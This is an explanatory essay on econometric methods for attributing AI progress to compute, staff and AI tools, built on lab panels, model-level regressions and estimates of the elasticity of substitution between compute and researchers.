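# Comparing AI labs to separate the contributions of compute, staff and AI tools to AI progress

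## What a comparison between labs can show

AI labs are organisations that train their own large AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Open-weight labs, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, publish the trained parameters of their models so that anyone can run them.

AI labs all use roughly the same inputs to build models. They need compute, the arithmetic that chips carry out, to train a model and to run the experiments that come before. They need staff, mainly researchers and engineers. In the last two years they have also come to rely on AI tools, using their own models to write code and run experiments for their researchers.

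Forecasters want to know how much compute, staff and AI tools each contribute to the yearly improvement in AI models. If progress comes mostly from compute, it should slow when chips, power or money run short. If it comes mostly from research labour, AI systems that can do that labour could speed progress up a great deal, and the better models that result could do even more of the labour. Labs have different amounts of these inputs, and researchers have tried to use the differences to estimate how much each input contributes.

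### Why industry totals do not settle the question

The obvious place to look is the industry as a whole, and the trouble there is that everything has grown at once. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gather the published rates. The stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, the compute that goes into training a notable model has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, and headcount at leading labs grew 2- to 3-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. AI use started later and has grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding by its own models had risen 100-fold in six months. Spending by OpenAI's researchers on coding agents was doubling roughly every month by October, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the industry,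 and many of the public figures on labs come from it.)

Capability has also risen steadily. On Epoch's capability index, explained below, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) gives a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, an increase of about 15 points a year.

Suppose those 15 points come from compute that grows 4-fold a year and staff that grows 2.5-fold. In natural logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, the yearly growth is 1.39 for compute and 0.92 for staff. Compute could explain all 15 points if each log unit added 10.8 points, and so could staff if each log unit added 16.4. A mix of 5.4 for compute and 8.2 for staff also gives 15, as do endless other mixes. More years of data do not help while growth stays steady, because each year gives the same equation.

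Cunningham and colleagues face this attribution problem in their own calibration. They need the growth rate of total research effort, which they define as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending, but they do not know the shares. They put the growth of both staff and experimental compute at roughly 3-fold a year and assume that spending on AI labour is still small, so the average is about 3-fold whatever the weights on staff and compute. That is fine for their purpose, but when two inputs grow at the same rate, nobody can work out their weights from the growth of the total.

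Evidence from outside the comparison can separate out the contribution of compute. Researchers have trained models of different sizes with the same methods and fitted "scaling laws", which relate training compute to performance. They can subtract the gain a scaling law predicts from the gain they observe, and they call the remainder algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues liken it to the residual that economists use to measure productivity. The estimates they collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for only the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of small models, to 10-fold a year for the whole process. A 3-fold gain would mean that a given capability needs a third of the compute it needed a year before. Even a perfect estimate would not separate the contributions of staff, experiments and AI tools, which are all included in the remainder and also rose together.

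An experiment would separate the contributions most clearly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give their teams randomised amounts of research labour and experimental compute, though they concede that this would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, they propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Outsiders can do neither, but they can observe, to some extent, how labs' growth rates differ. If one lab's compute grew faster than its rivals' while its staff grew at the same rate as theirs, and its models then improved faster, that would be some evidence that the compute was the cause.

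### Measuring inputs and capability

Compute is measured differently for models and for labs. A single model's compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, written FLOP. A whole lab's compute is either a stock of chips, usually converted into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, or yearly spending in dollars. These measures are not interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went into final training runs, so a lab's total mostly reflects its experiments. The totals are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives only a range for DeepMind, from 1 to 2.5 million.

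Staff is usually measured by headcount. Epoch AI tries to count full-time permanent employees, using company statements and press reports. It counts the main AI division at Google but everyone at OpenAI, including support staff. AI tool use has no standard measure. A researcher could use spending on coding agents, the share of research compute that runs them, or what employees report in surveys. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research budgets that goes to running AI models as researchers.

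The simplest measure of a lab's output is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions scored from 0 to 100%. Each benchmark is useful only for a short time, because it can't separate labs when its questions are too hard or too easy for current models. In the data that Epoch AI used to interpret its index, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 already scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, but 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Comparing labs by the mock AIME in 2023, or by GSM8K after 2023, would therefore show almost no differences.

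The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets round this by joining many benchmarks into a single scale, 41 of them in Epoch AI's current description. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and resembles item response theory, which examiners developed so that they could compare students who had sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI fits all of these at once, so that the scores come as close as possible to

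expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope sets how sharply the score changes on either side. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. By convention, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two, with a 90% interval around each score.

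Two features make the ECI suitable for comparing labs. First, according to Epoch AI (2025), it can compare frontier models with models that used 100,000 times less training compute. Second, Epoch calculates it only from benchmark results. If the index also used a model's training compute or the lab that made it, a regression of ECI on compute would partly reflect those inputs.

Equal steps on the capability scale still do not represent equal gains in capability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the scale to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because modelling assumptions determine the spacing between scores. This causes limited error when comparing labs with similar scores, since any distortion affects them about equally. It is a much bigger problem when comparing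 a small lab's rise from 100 to 115 with a leader's rise from 150 to 165.

A model's score also depends on the test settings. In Epoch's 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an ECI of 138.1 when it answers directly and 142.5 when it can first write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. A comparison therefore needs a rule for turning a lab's many models and settings into one number a year, and the natural choice is the highest score any of its models had reached.

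### The basic regression

With one capability score and three inputs for each lab in each year, the standard tool is a regression of this form:

capability of lab i in year t = lab effect + year effect + b1 × ln(compute) + b2 × ln(staff) + b3 × (AI tool use) + error

The lab effect is a constant for each lab that captures whatever about the lab stays the same over the whole period, such as an unusually good founding team or a private source of data. Without it, a lab that was always both better and richer would make compute look more powerful than it is.

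The year effect is a constant for each year, shared by all labs. It absorbs anything that helped all labs at once, such as a published training method or a new generation of chips. It also absorbs the growth in compute and staff that all labs had in common, which caused the problem in the industry totals.

The researcher wants to estimate the coefficients b1, b2 and b3. Because compute enters as a logarithm, b1 is the number of ECI points associated with one more log unit of compute, at the same level of staff and AI use. Doubling compute adds 0.69 log units, so it would add 0.69 × b1 points. Likewise, doubling staff would add 0.69 × b2 points. Economists normally use elasticities, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. b1 is an elasticity only if one treats ECI as the logarithm of capability, as Cunningham and colleagues do. AI tool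 use enters the equation without a logarithm because it is zero in the early years, and zero has no logarithm.

The error term is everything else, including luck with a training run and noise in the benchmarks.

With both sets of constants included, the regression measures whether labs whose compute grew faster than average also improved faster than average. To estimate how much compute contributed to progress across the industry, a researcher multiplies b1 by the total growth in compute. This assumes that the relationship between compute and capability seen in differences between labs also holds for growth they share. That assumption can fail when one lab pays for research that all labs learn from, because the research raises every lab's capability and the year effect absorbs that gain.

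### A worked example: Anthropic and OpenAI

The subtraction leaves the difference between the labs' growth rates in compute spending, which are 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026), reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The quarterly figure is close to $40 billion at an annual rate, about ninety times the 2023 total.

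| Compute spending | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 4-fold | 3-fold |
| The same in natural logs | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| Shared growth, which the year effect removes | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Left over | +0.14 | −0.14 |

So a difference that sounds large puts each lab only 0.14 away from the average, about 12% of the shared growth. The other 88% or so cancels out when the labs are compared.

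Whether 0.14 is enough depends on how precisely one can measure capability. Cunningham and colleagues regress ECI on the logarithm of training compute across individual models and get a slope of roughly 6.5 points per log unit. Nobody has shown that this slope carries over to a lab's compute spending, but it gives a rough sense of scale. Anthropic's compute grows 0.29 log units a year faster than OpenAI's, so it would gain about 1.9 points a year on OpenAI from compute alone. That is less than half as much as a reasoning allowance changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's score.

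The estimate of b1 is sensitive to measurement error. If the measured gap in yearly ECI growth is off by one point, the estimate moves by 3.5. Multiplying that by the shared growth of 1.24 shifts compute's estimated contribution to the industry's 15 points a year by more than 4 points. Measuring over a longer period reduces this sensitivity. Over three years, the gap in log compute widens to 0.86, so a one-point error in the change over the whole period moves b1 by only 1.2.

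The definition of compute matters at this scale too. You's figures cover all compute spending, including the cost of serving customers. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports from the filing that Anthropic's total compute spending grew 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that spending on compute for training, research and internal use was at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. If both minimums are the true amounts, this part grew about 4.9-fold. The two growth rates then differ by about 0.25 in logs, nearly as much as the whole gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

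With only two labs, a comparison cannot separate the contributions of compute and staff if both inputs grow at a steady rate in each lab. Once the comparison accounts for lab and year effects, what remains of each input is a straight line over time, and the two lines are exact multiples of each other. A third lab with a different pattern of growth would separate compute from staff. Separating three inputs takes at least four labs, unless growth is uneven from year to year.

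### Adding open-weight labs

Comparing more labs would help, and the open-weight labs are attractive because they are so much smaller. According to Epoch AI's overview of the industry, the six leading Chinese AI firms, several of which publish their models' weights, together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, or about one-thirtieth as much per firm. Compute budgets may not track revenue, but if they differ by a similar ratio, the gap in the natural log of compute would be about 3.4, twelve times the gap that a year of faster growth opens between Anthropic and OpenAI.

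Records can also be better for some labs than for others. According to a reply under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, training-compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. When Epoch AI broke down company spending, it could separate staff costs for MiniMax and Z.ai but not for Anthropic.

Adding open-weight labs widens the differences in compute, but a regression with lab effects cannot use most of that added variation. If Z.ai always had a thirtieth of OpenAI's compute, its lab effect would absorb the gap, and only changes in the ratio would help estimate the effect of compute. A researcher can drop the lab effects and compare levels instead, but that mixes the effect of compute with the effects of everything else that sets a small Chinese lab apart from OpenAI. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how misleading that comparison could be. It is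 the top open-weight model on Epoch's version of the index for cybersecurity, and it scores where the best closed models stood only six or seven months earlier. This could mean that compute hardly matters, but it could just as well mean that Z.ai learns from the labs ahead of it.

### What has to hold

We can read b1, b2 and b3 as the effects of compute, staff and AI tools only if the following conditions are roughly true.

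- Labs must not choose their inputs in response to productivity that the researcher cannot see, yet Anthropic, by Epoch AI's account, moved to secure more compute because demand for its models was growing fast.
- The researcher must measure each input the same way at every lab, or a difference in bookkeeping will pass for a difference in compute or staff.
- There must be enough labs that one lucky model cannot decide the result.
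- One lab's inputs must not affect another lab's output, whether through published research, departing employees or copied models.

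## Regressions on individual models

A researcher can compare individual models instead of whole labs. Labs have released hundreds of models, and a lab often trains models of very different sizes in the same year, so compute no longer rises together with everything else at the lab. But this comparison can't estimate the contributions of staff or AI tools, because nobody has figures for how much of either went into each model.

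In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) ran a regression of this kind on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether the leading developers have private techniques (a "secret sauce") that get better performance from the same compute, or simply train with more compute than everyone else.

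### The data and the regression

Mertens and colleagues measure capability by one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. They correct each score for lucky guesses and convert it to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. A score of 50% becomes 0 and a score of 80% becomes 1.39. They then fit

log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

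Ten times more compute therefore adds 0.789, which would take a model from 50% to 69%. The period effect works like the year effect in a panel of labs, but with only three periods: October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. The developer effect is the same as the lab effect. Ten major developers each have their own, and the rest are grouped by whether they train small, medium or large models, with one effect per group. These effects are measured relative to the group that trains small models. The model effect is what the other terms leave unexplained.

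Training compute is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens (word fragments), a standard approximation. Most of the models come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that closed in March 2025. Many are fine-tuned versions, which are finished models that someone trained a little further. Where the extra training data are unknown, a fine-tuned model gets the token count of its base model. Since 211 base models account for 770 entries on the leaderboard, the sample has far fewer separate training runs than models.

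For 16 closed models, the study uses estimates from LifeArchitect, a website that tracks AI models, and describes these estimates as very uncertain. It excludes ten reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computation while answering, because the data do not include that computation.

Mertens and colleagues use a Shapley decomposition to split up the differences in scores. Some developers train mostly large models, so the share of the variation that compute and developer each seem to explain depends on which one enters the regression first. The Shapley method averages the results over every order. Compute explains 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% across the 122 models from major developers. Developer effects explain 14 to 18%, and up to 34% when the sample is split by model size. In the full sample, 47% of the variation is left over as model effects.

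Release period explains only 3 to 10% of the variation. Shared progress could still be fast, because a method that helps every model equally creates no differences between models released in the same period.

### Effects as compute multiples

An effect of 0.7 log-odds is hard to interpret, so Mertens and colleagues convert effects into multiples of compute. Suppose a developer's models score higher than those of the small developers at the same compute. A small developer could close the gap by multiplying its compute by some number M. Multiplying compute by M adds 0.789 × log10(M) to the log-odds, so the gap closes when this equals the developer effect:

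M = 10^(effect / 0.789)

The same formula works for periods. The effect for the last period is 0.692, and 0.692 / 0.789 is 0.877, so M is 10^0.877, or 7.5. A developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period to get the same score.

The table shows the formula's results for seven of the developers. The 95% ranges come from the published standard errors, with the slope fixed at 0.789.

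| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Compute multiple | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | about 60 | 37 to 99 |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6.2 | 2.0 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 4.8 | 1.0 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8.2 |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 8.7 | 0.2 to 380 |

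The study is therefore least informative about the closed labs, which are the ones most forecasters care about. OpenAI could be five times less efficient than a small developer or hundreds of times more efficient. The range is this wide because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no models in the smaller half of the major developers' sample. Comparing them with developers of small models requires extrapolating along the slope, which has a standard error of 0.192. For two models whose compute differs 1,000-fold, an error of that size shifts the expected gap by 0.58 log-odds, which is most of OpenAI's standard error.

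The ranking also changes with the models in the sample. In the full sample, Microsoft is about six times as efficient as OpenAI. When Mertens and colleagues keep only the larger half of the major developers' models, the slope falls to 0.467 and OpenAI is about three times as efficient as Microsoft. So Microsoft's 60-fold advantage is probably due more to its small models, some of which it trained on text generated by other models, than to its efficiency as a lab.

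### Compute at the frontier

The paper's headline result, that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, rests on a comparison of two models. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a difference of 2.5 log-odds. Mertens and colleagues put Llama 2 at 10^23.9 FLOP and GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6, a 5,000-fold increase. At 0.789 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, that accounts for 2.9 log-odds, more than the entire gain. The model effect then has to be negative, at −1.3, which would mean that GPT-4.5 did much worse for its compute than Llama 2 did.

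A simpler explanation for that negative number is that GPT-4.5 used less compute than the study assumes. The study's figure of 10^27.6 FLOP is one of the LifeArchitect estimates, and it is eight times the compute of the largest known training run. According to Epoch AI, that run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used the same amount, compute contributes 2.2 instead of 2.9, which would still be by far the largest part of the gain but no longer all of it.

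| Contribution in log-odds | GPT-4.5, as published | GPT-4.5 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP | DeepSeek V3, in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +2.2 | +1.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Model | −1.3 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Gain implied by the two scores | +2.5 | +2.5 | +1.8 |

The choice of slope matters even more. Because frontier models are large, it may be better to use the slope from the larger half of the major developers' models, which is 0.467. With this slope, compute contributes 1.7 on the published figure for GPT-4.5 and 1.3 on the lower one, or about half of the gain. But 0.467 may be too low, because random errors in an input pull its estimated coefficient towards zero, and the compute figures are least accurate for the largest models. I consider both slopes uncertain.

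Mertens and colleagues anticipated the objection about third-party estimates and repeated their analysis without them. This leaves 793 models, and the best model of the last period becomes DeepSeek V3, which scored 73.2%. Compute contributes 1.5 to the gain. The paper reports a total gain of 2.5, but the gain calculated from the two scores is 1.8 and the four components add up to 1.2, so the table contains at least one mistake. If the 1.5 is right, compute still explains about four fifths of the 1.8. The paper concludes that scale remains dominant.

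I doubt that the figure of 1.5 for the contribution of compute is right. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek reports that it has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives the study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP if all 671 billion parameters are counted. Counting only the active ones, which account for nearly all the arithmetic, gives about 10^24.5 FLOP and lowers the contribution of compute from 1.5 to about 0.5. The 0.5 is only a rough figure, because correcting the estimates for every mixture-of-experts model would also change the slope. The same overcount would make DeepSeek look wasteful, which may be why it has the lowest multiple of the ten major developers.

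### What a developer effect contains

Each developer effect is the average amount by which a developer's models beat the prediction from compute and release date. It doesn't measure the quality of a lab's researchers alone, because more experiments, better data, training on the outputs of a stronger model, or tuning models for exams like MMLU-Pro would also raise it.

The regression includes only the compute that trained the model, which can be a tenth of what a lab uses for research and development, as the estimate for OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests. If one lab runs ten times as many experiments as another and finds a better recipe, its models will score higher for the same training compute, and the regression will attribute the difference to the developer. The 0.789 is therefore the return to a bigger training run with the lab's methods held fixed, and leaves out what a lab would gain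 by using extra compute for experiments.

A researcher could try to explain the developer effects with headcount or research budgets, but there are only ten effects, and the three for the leading closed labs are close to useless. Mertens and colleagues tried something similar with model size. They estimated that developers whose models were ten times larger had compute multiples 6.6 points lower, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

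Each developer effect is also constant over the whole two and a half years. If OpenAI doubled its staff in that time and its methods improved as a result, the improvement would appear in the period effects, if other labs improved too, or in the model effects. The model effects are large: even after the regression accounts for developer and period, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile turns compute into scores 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. On MATH Level 5, a test of competition mathematics, the gap is 186-fold. Because models from the same lab vary so much, a developer with only a few models in the sample can look good or bad by luck.

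The analysis omits AI tools, and its sample ends before labs used them heavily. The lack of reasoning models is a more immediate limitation, because they now dominate the frontier. Mertens and colleagues report that when they add the ten reasoning models they had excluded, frontier progress depends less on scale, although compute remains the biggest factor.

### How fast algorithms improve

The period effects estimate algorithmic progress, which in practice includes better data as well as better algorithms. About 19 months separate the middle of the first period from the middle of the last, so a 7.5-fold gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year. That is in line with older estimates, such as the 2- to 6-fold a year that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) quotes from a 2024 study.

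However, the estimates behind the yearly average do not rise steadily. The effect for the middle period is 0.702, slightly higher than the 0.692 for the last. Taken literally, this means all the shared progress happened between the first and second periods. Three broad periods and one benchmark are probably too crude to give a yearly rate. On MATH Level 5, the same method gives an 11-fold gain instead of 7.5-fold.

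#### Differences between labs

Most other estimates do not include developer effects. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho admits that one of his own papers assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, which he calls "clearly false". Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) describes how differences in methods between labs can bias estimates. If the labs with the best methods also train the largest models, a regression will attribute some of the effect of those methods to compute and underestimate algorithmic progress. If those labs train smaller models, it will overestimate algorithmic progress. Ho says the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his paper's estimate.

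Developer effects solve part of this, but they do not help if a lab saves its best methods for its largest models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, deals with the problem by estimating the slope only within families of models that share a training recipe, so that only size differs. Three families had enough data, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. On the paper's original capability scale, one natural log unit of compute adds 0.168 on average. Frontier models gained 0.297 a year beyond what their compute predicts. The conversion used for developer effects, but with natural logarithms, gives e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold a year.

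The estimate depends heavily on the model family. The slopes from LLaMA and LLaMA 2 give 5-fold and 4-fold, while the lower slope from LLaMA 3.1 gives 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is 1- to 50-fold. The paper found no explanation for the low LLaMA 3.1 slope but kept it in the average. Epoch switched to a Bayesian model for fitting the ECI in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, so the estimate is based on the older version.

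#### Catching up

Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes a series of capability levels and, for each one, finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line fitted to those models' training compute over time gives the rate of progress at that level. The average across levels, weighted by judgement, is about 60-fold a year.

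The two kinds of estimate conflict less than they seem to. Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro. The compute required fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and about 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Shared progress contributed 0.7 log-odds to the 50-fold drop, and the move from Google to Nvidia, which has a much higher developer effect, contributed 0.8. A line through the record holders therefore reflects both shared progress and the switch to more efficient developers. It indicates how soon a follower can match an old frontier model, but it is a poor guide to how fast the typical lab's methods improve.

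#### Gains that depend on scale

All of these estimates assume that a better method multiplies everyone's compute by the same amount. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models. They replaced newer components of a modern Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with older ones. Most of the newer components each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. They also compared Transformers with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew as the models got better. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

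Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these curves to the compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, a better balance between model size and training data gives 3.7-fold, and everything else they count gives 2.6-fold. These multiply to about 3,400-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two gains, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms.

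If this is right, a lab can appear to make algorithmic progress just by buying more chips. In one example from the paper, a series of increasingly large models with the same modern design shows algorithmic progress of 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but none when compared with ordinary Transformers. This complicates comparisons between labs, because part of what looks like better research at a rich lab is due to its compute, and small labs that adopt the same methods gain less from them.

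The weak point is how far the results are extrapolated. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments all used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions are about models with up to a million times more compute.

The regressions on real models offer some support. In the larger half of the major developers' models, the period effect of 0.799 and the slope of 0.467 imply a 51-fold gain from shared progress. In the smaller half, the gain is 1.7-fold and indistinguishable from no gain. Scale-dependent methods would produce this difference, but bad compute data could also inflate the 51-fold estimate by making the slope too low. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope became steeper over time. It rose by 0.160 between the first and last periods, but with a standard error of 0.193, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the slope changed.

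#### Why the rate matters

Ho's best guess for the gain in efficiency, including the later stages of training that most studies miss, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. He is suspicious of this estimate because it implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3, which came out almost six years apart but are not very different in design. He thinks better training data explains much of the gap.

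Forecasts are sensitive to this range. Cunningham and colleagues measure the return to research by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. With research effort growing 3-fold a year, the return is 0.7 if efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year, 1.0 if it grows 3-fold and 2.1 if it grows 10-fold. In their model, the return is one of three factors whose product must exceed one for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself, so the highest of these estimates makes the product three times as large as the lowest does. They say that data on the training compute of models released after 2024 would narrow the range.

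## Panels of labs over time

Regressions on individual models leave out staff. Outsiders do have estimates of how many people each lab employs, so a study of compute and staff together has to follow whole labs from year to year. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, appear to have built the only panel of this kind. It covers DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Their regressions use 27 observations, each of which is one lab in one year. (The years they list add up to only 25.)

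Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, which measures how readily labs replace one with the other when relative prices change. They did not estimate how much each contributes to capability.

### Why substitution matters

AI systems that can do AI research would add a great deal of research labour but no chips. The extra labour could make up for scarce chips if it were used to choose and design experiments better. But if ideas can only be tested on thousands of chips, most of the extra labour would go unused.

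Whitfill and Wu combine the two inputs into a single quantity, research effort F, with a constant-elasticity formula:

F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × H^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

K is research compute, H is labour, γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the weights are equal and both inputs start at 1, so that effort is also 1, and labour then grows 100-fold while compute stays the same. Effort grows 30-fold if σ is 2, and 10-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, effort almost doubles, but it stays below 2 however much labour is added.

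Before this study, the debate relied on evidence from manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument by Epoch AI, which cited an estimated elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. In the example above, that elasticity would cap research effort at 5 times its starting level. Epoch thought it was low enough for runaway progress to fizzle out without more chips, though it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

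Whitfill and Wu put research effort into an equation for how fast algorithms improve:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for wasted effort when many people work in parallel. Once AI can replace researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour grows with A. If σ is above 1, progress becomes explosive when φ + λ > 1. If σ is 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and progress is explosive only if φ alone exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then produce explosive progress without help from AI.

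A reader of an early draft pointed out that better algorithms should also let experiments use less compute. If experiments and AI labour both grow in proportion to A, then so does F, and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1 whatever σ is. Whitfill and Wu accepted the argument, provided the same progress helps both inputs. The argument fails if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, because better algorithms then increase the effective compute for experiments and for final training runs by the same factor, and the lab can run no more experiments than before.

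### From prices to an estimate

Nobody can observe research effort, so Whitfill and Wu infer σ from what labs buy. They assume that each lab gets the research effort it wants as cheaply as possible. If w is the wage and r is the price of compute, the lab minimises

w × H + r × K, for a given F

At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on staff. If it didn't, the lab could shift money to the better input and save. The ratio of the two inputs' marginal contributions therefore equals the ratio of their prices:

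(γ / (1 − γ)) × (K/H)^(−1/σ) = r/w

Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives the equation to estimate:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(γ / (1 − γ)) + σ × ln(w/r)

Whitfill and Wu regress the log of research compute per employee on the log of wages relative to compute prices, with an effect for each lab. The slope is their estimate of σ.

To see what the slope means, suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is 1, a lab doubles its compute per employee, and compute's share of its spending stays the same. If σ is above 1, the lab more than doubles its compute per employee, and compute's share rises. If σ is below 1, the lab increases its compute per employee by less than double, and compute's share falls.

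This equation doesn't include capability or any other output, so the estimate would have been identical if all four labs had bought the same inputs at the same prices and produced useless models. σ therefore describes how labs substitute one input for another, provided they choose well, but it can't show what each input contributes to AI progress.

### The data

| Variable | Source | Assumption |
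|---|---|---|
| Headcount | PitchBook, a commercial database of companies | Researchers are a constant share of employees |
| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); job adverts, salary websites and news for the rest | Where only salaries are available, they make up 40% of total pay |
| Compute price | Epoch AI's rental prices for chips, converted to a price per FLOP | Each lab used the cloud provider and chips that seem most likely |
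| Training compute | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up by lab and year | No change in years without a major release |
| Research compute | No direct data | Always one third of training compute |

The assumption about research compute is the weakest. It comes from a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Epoch AI puts the amounts at $1 billion and $3 billion, and notes that it isn't clear what the two categories mean. Epoch AI also estimates that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs that year. If so, OpenAI spent nine times as much on everything else as on final runs, which is 27 times the ratio of one third that Whitfill and Wu use.

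A constant error of this kind would not affect the slope. If true research compute is always 27 times the estimate, the regression only adds ln(27) to its constant. The slope is wrong only if the error changes as relative prices change. Another reader of the draft calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million for 2023 and 2024 together, when the company had reportedly spent $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied, correctly, that a constant factor does not affect the slope, but such a large error is unlikely to have stayed the same from DeepMind in 2014 to DeepSeek in 2024.

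Similarly, if the labs hired more salespeople and support staff as they acquired customers, headcount data overstate the growth in researchers and understate the growth in compute per researcher.

### Two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of σ is 2.58. When the price of compute halves relative to wages, a lab with this elasticity uses about six times as much compute per employee. If the estimate is right, compute and staff are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips need not stop AI researchers from speeding up progress.

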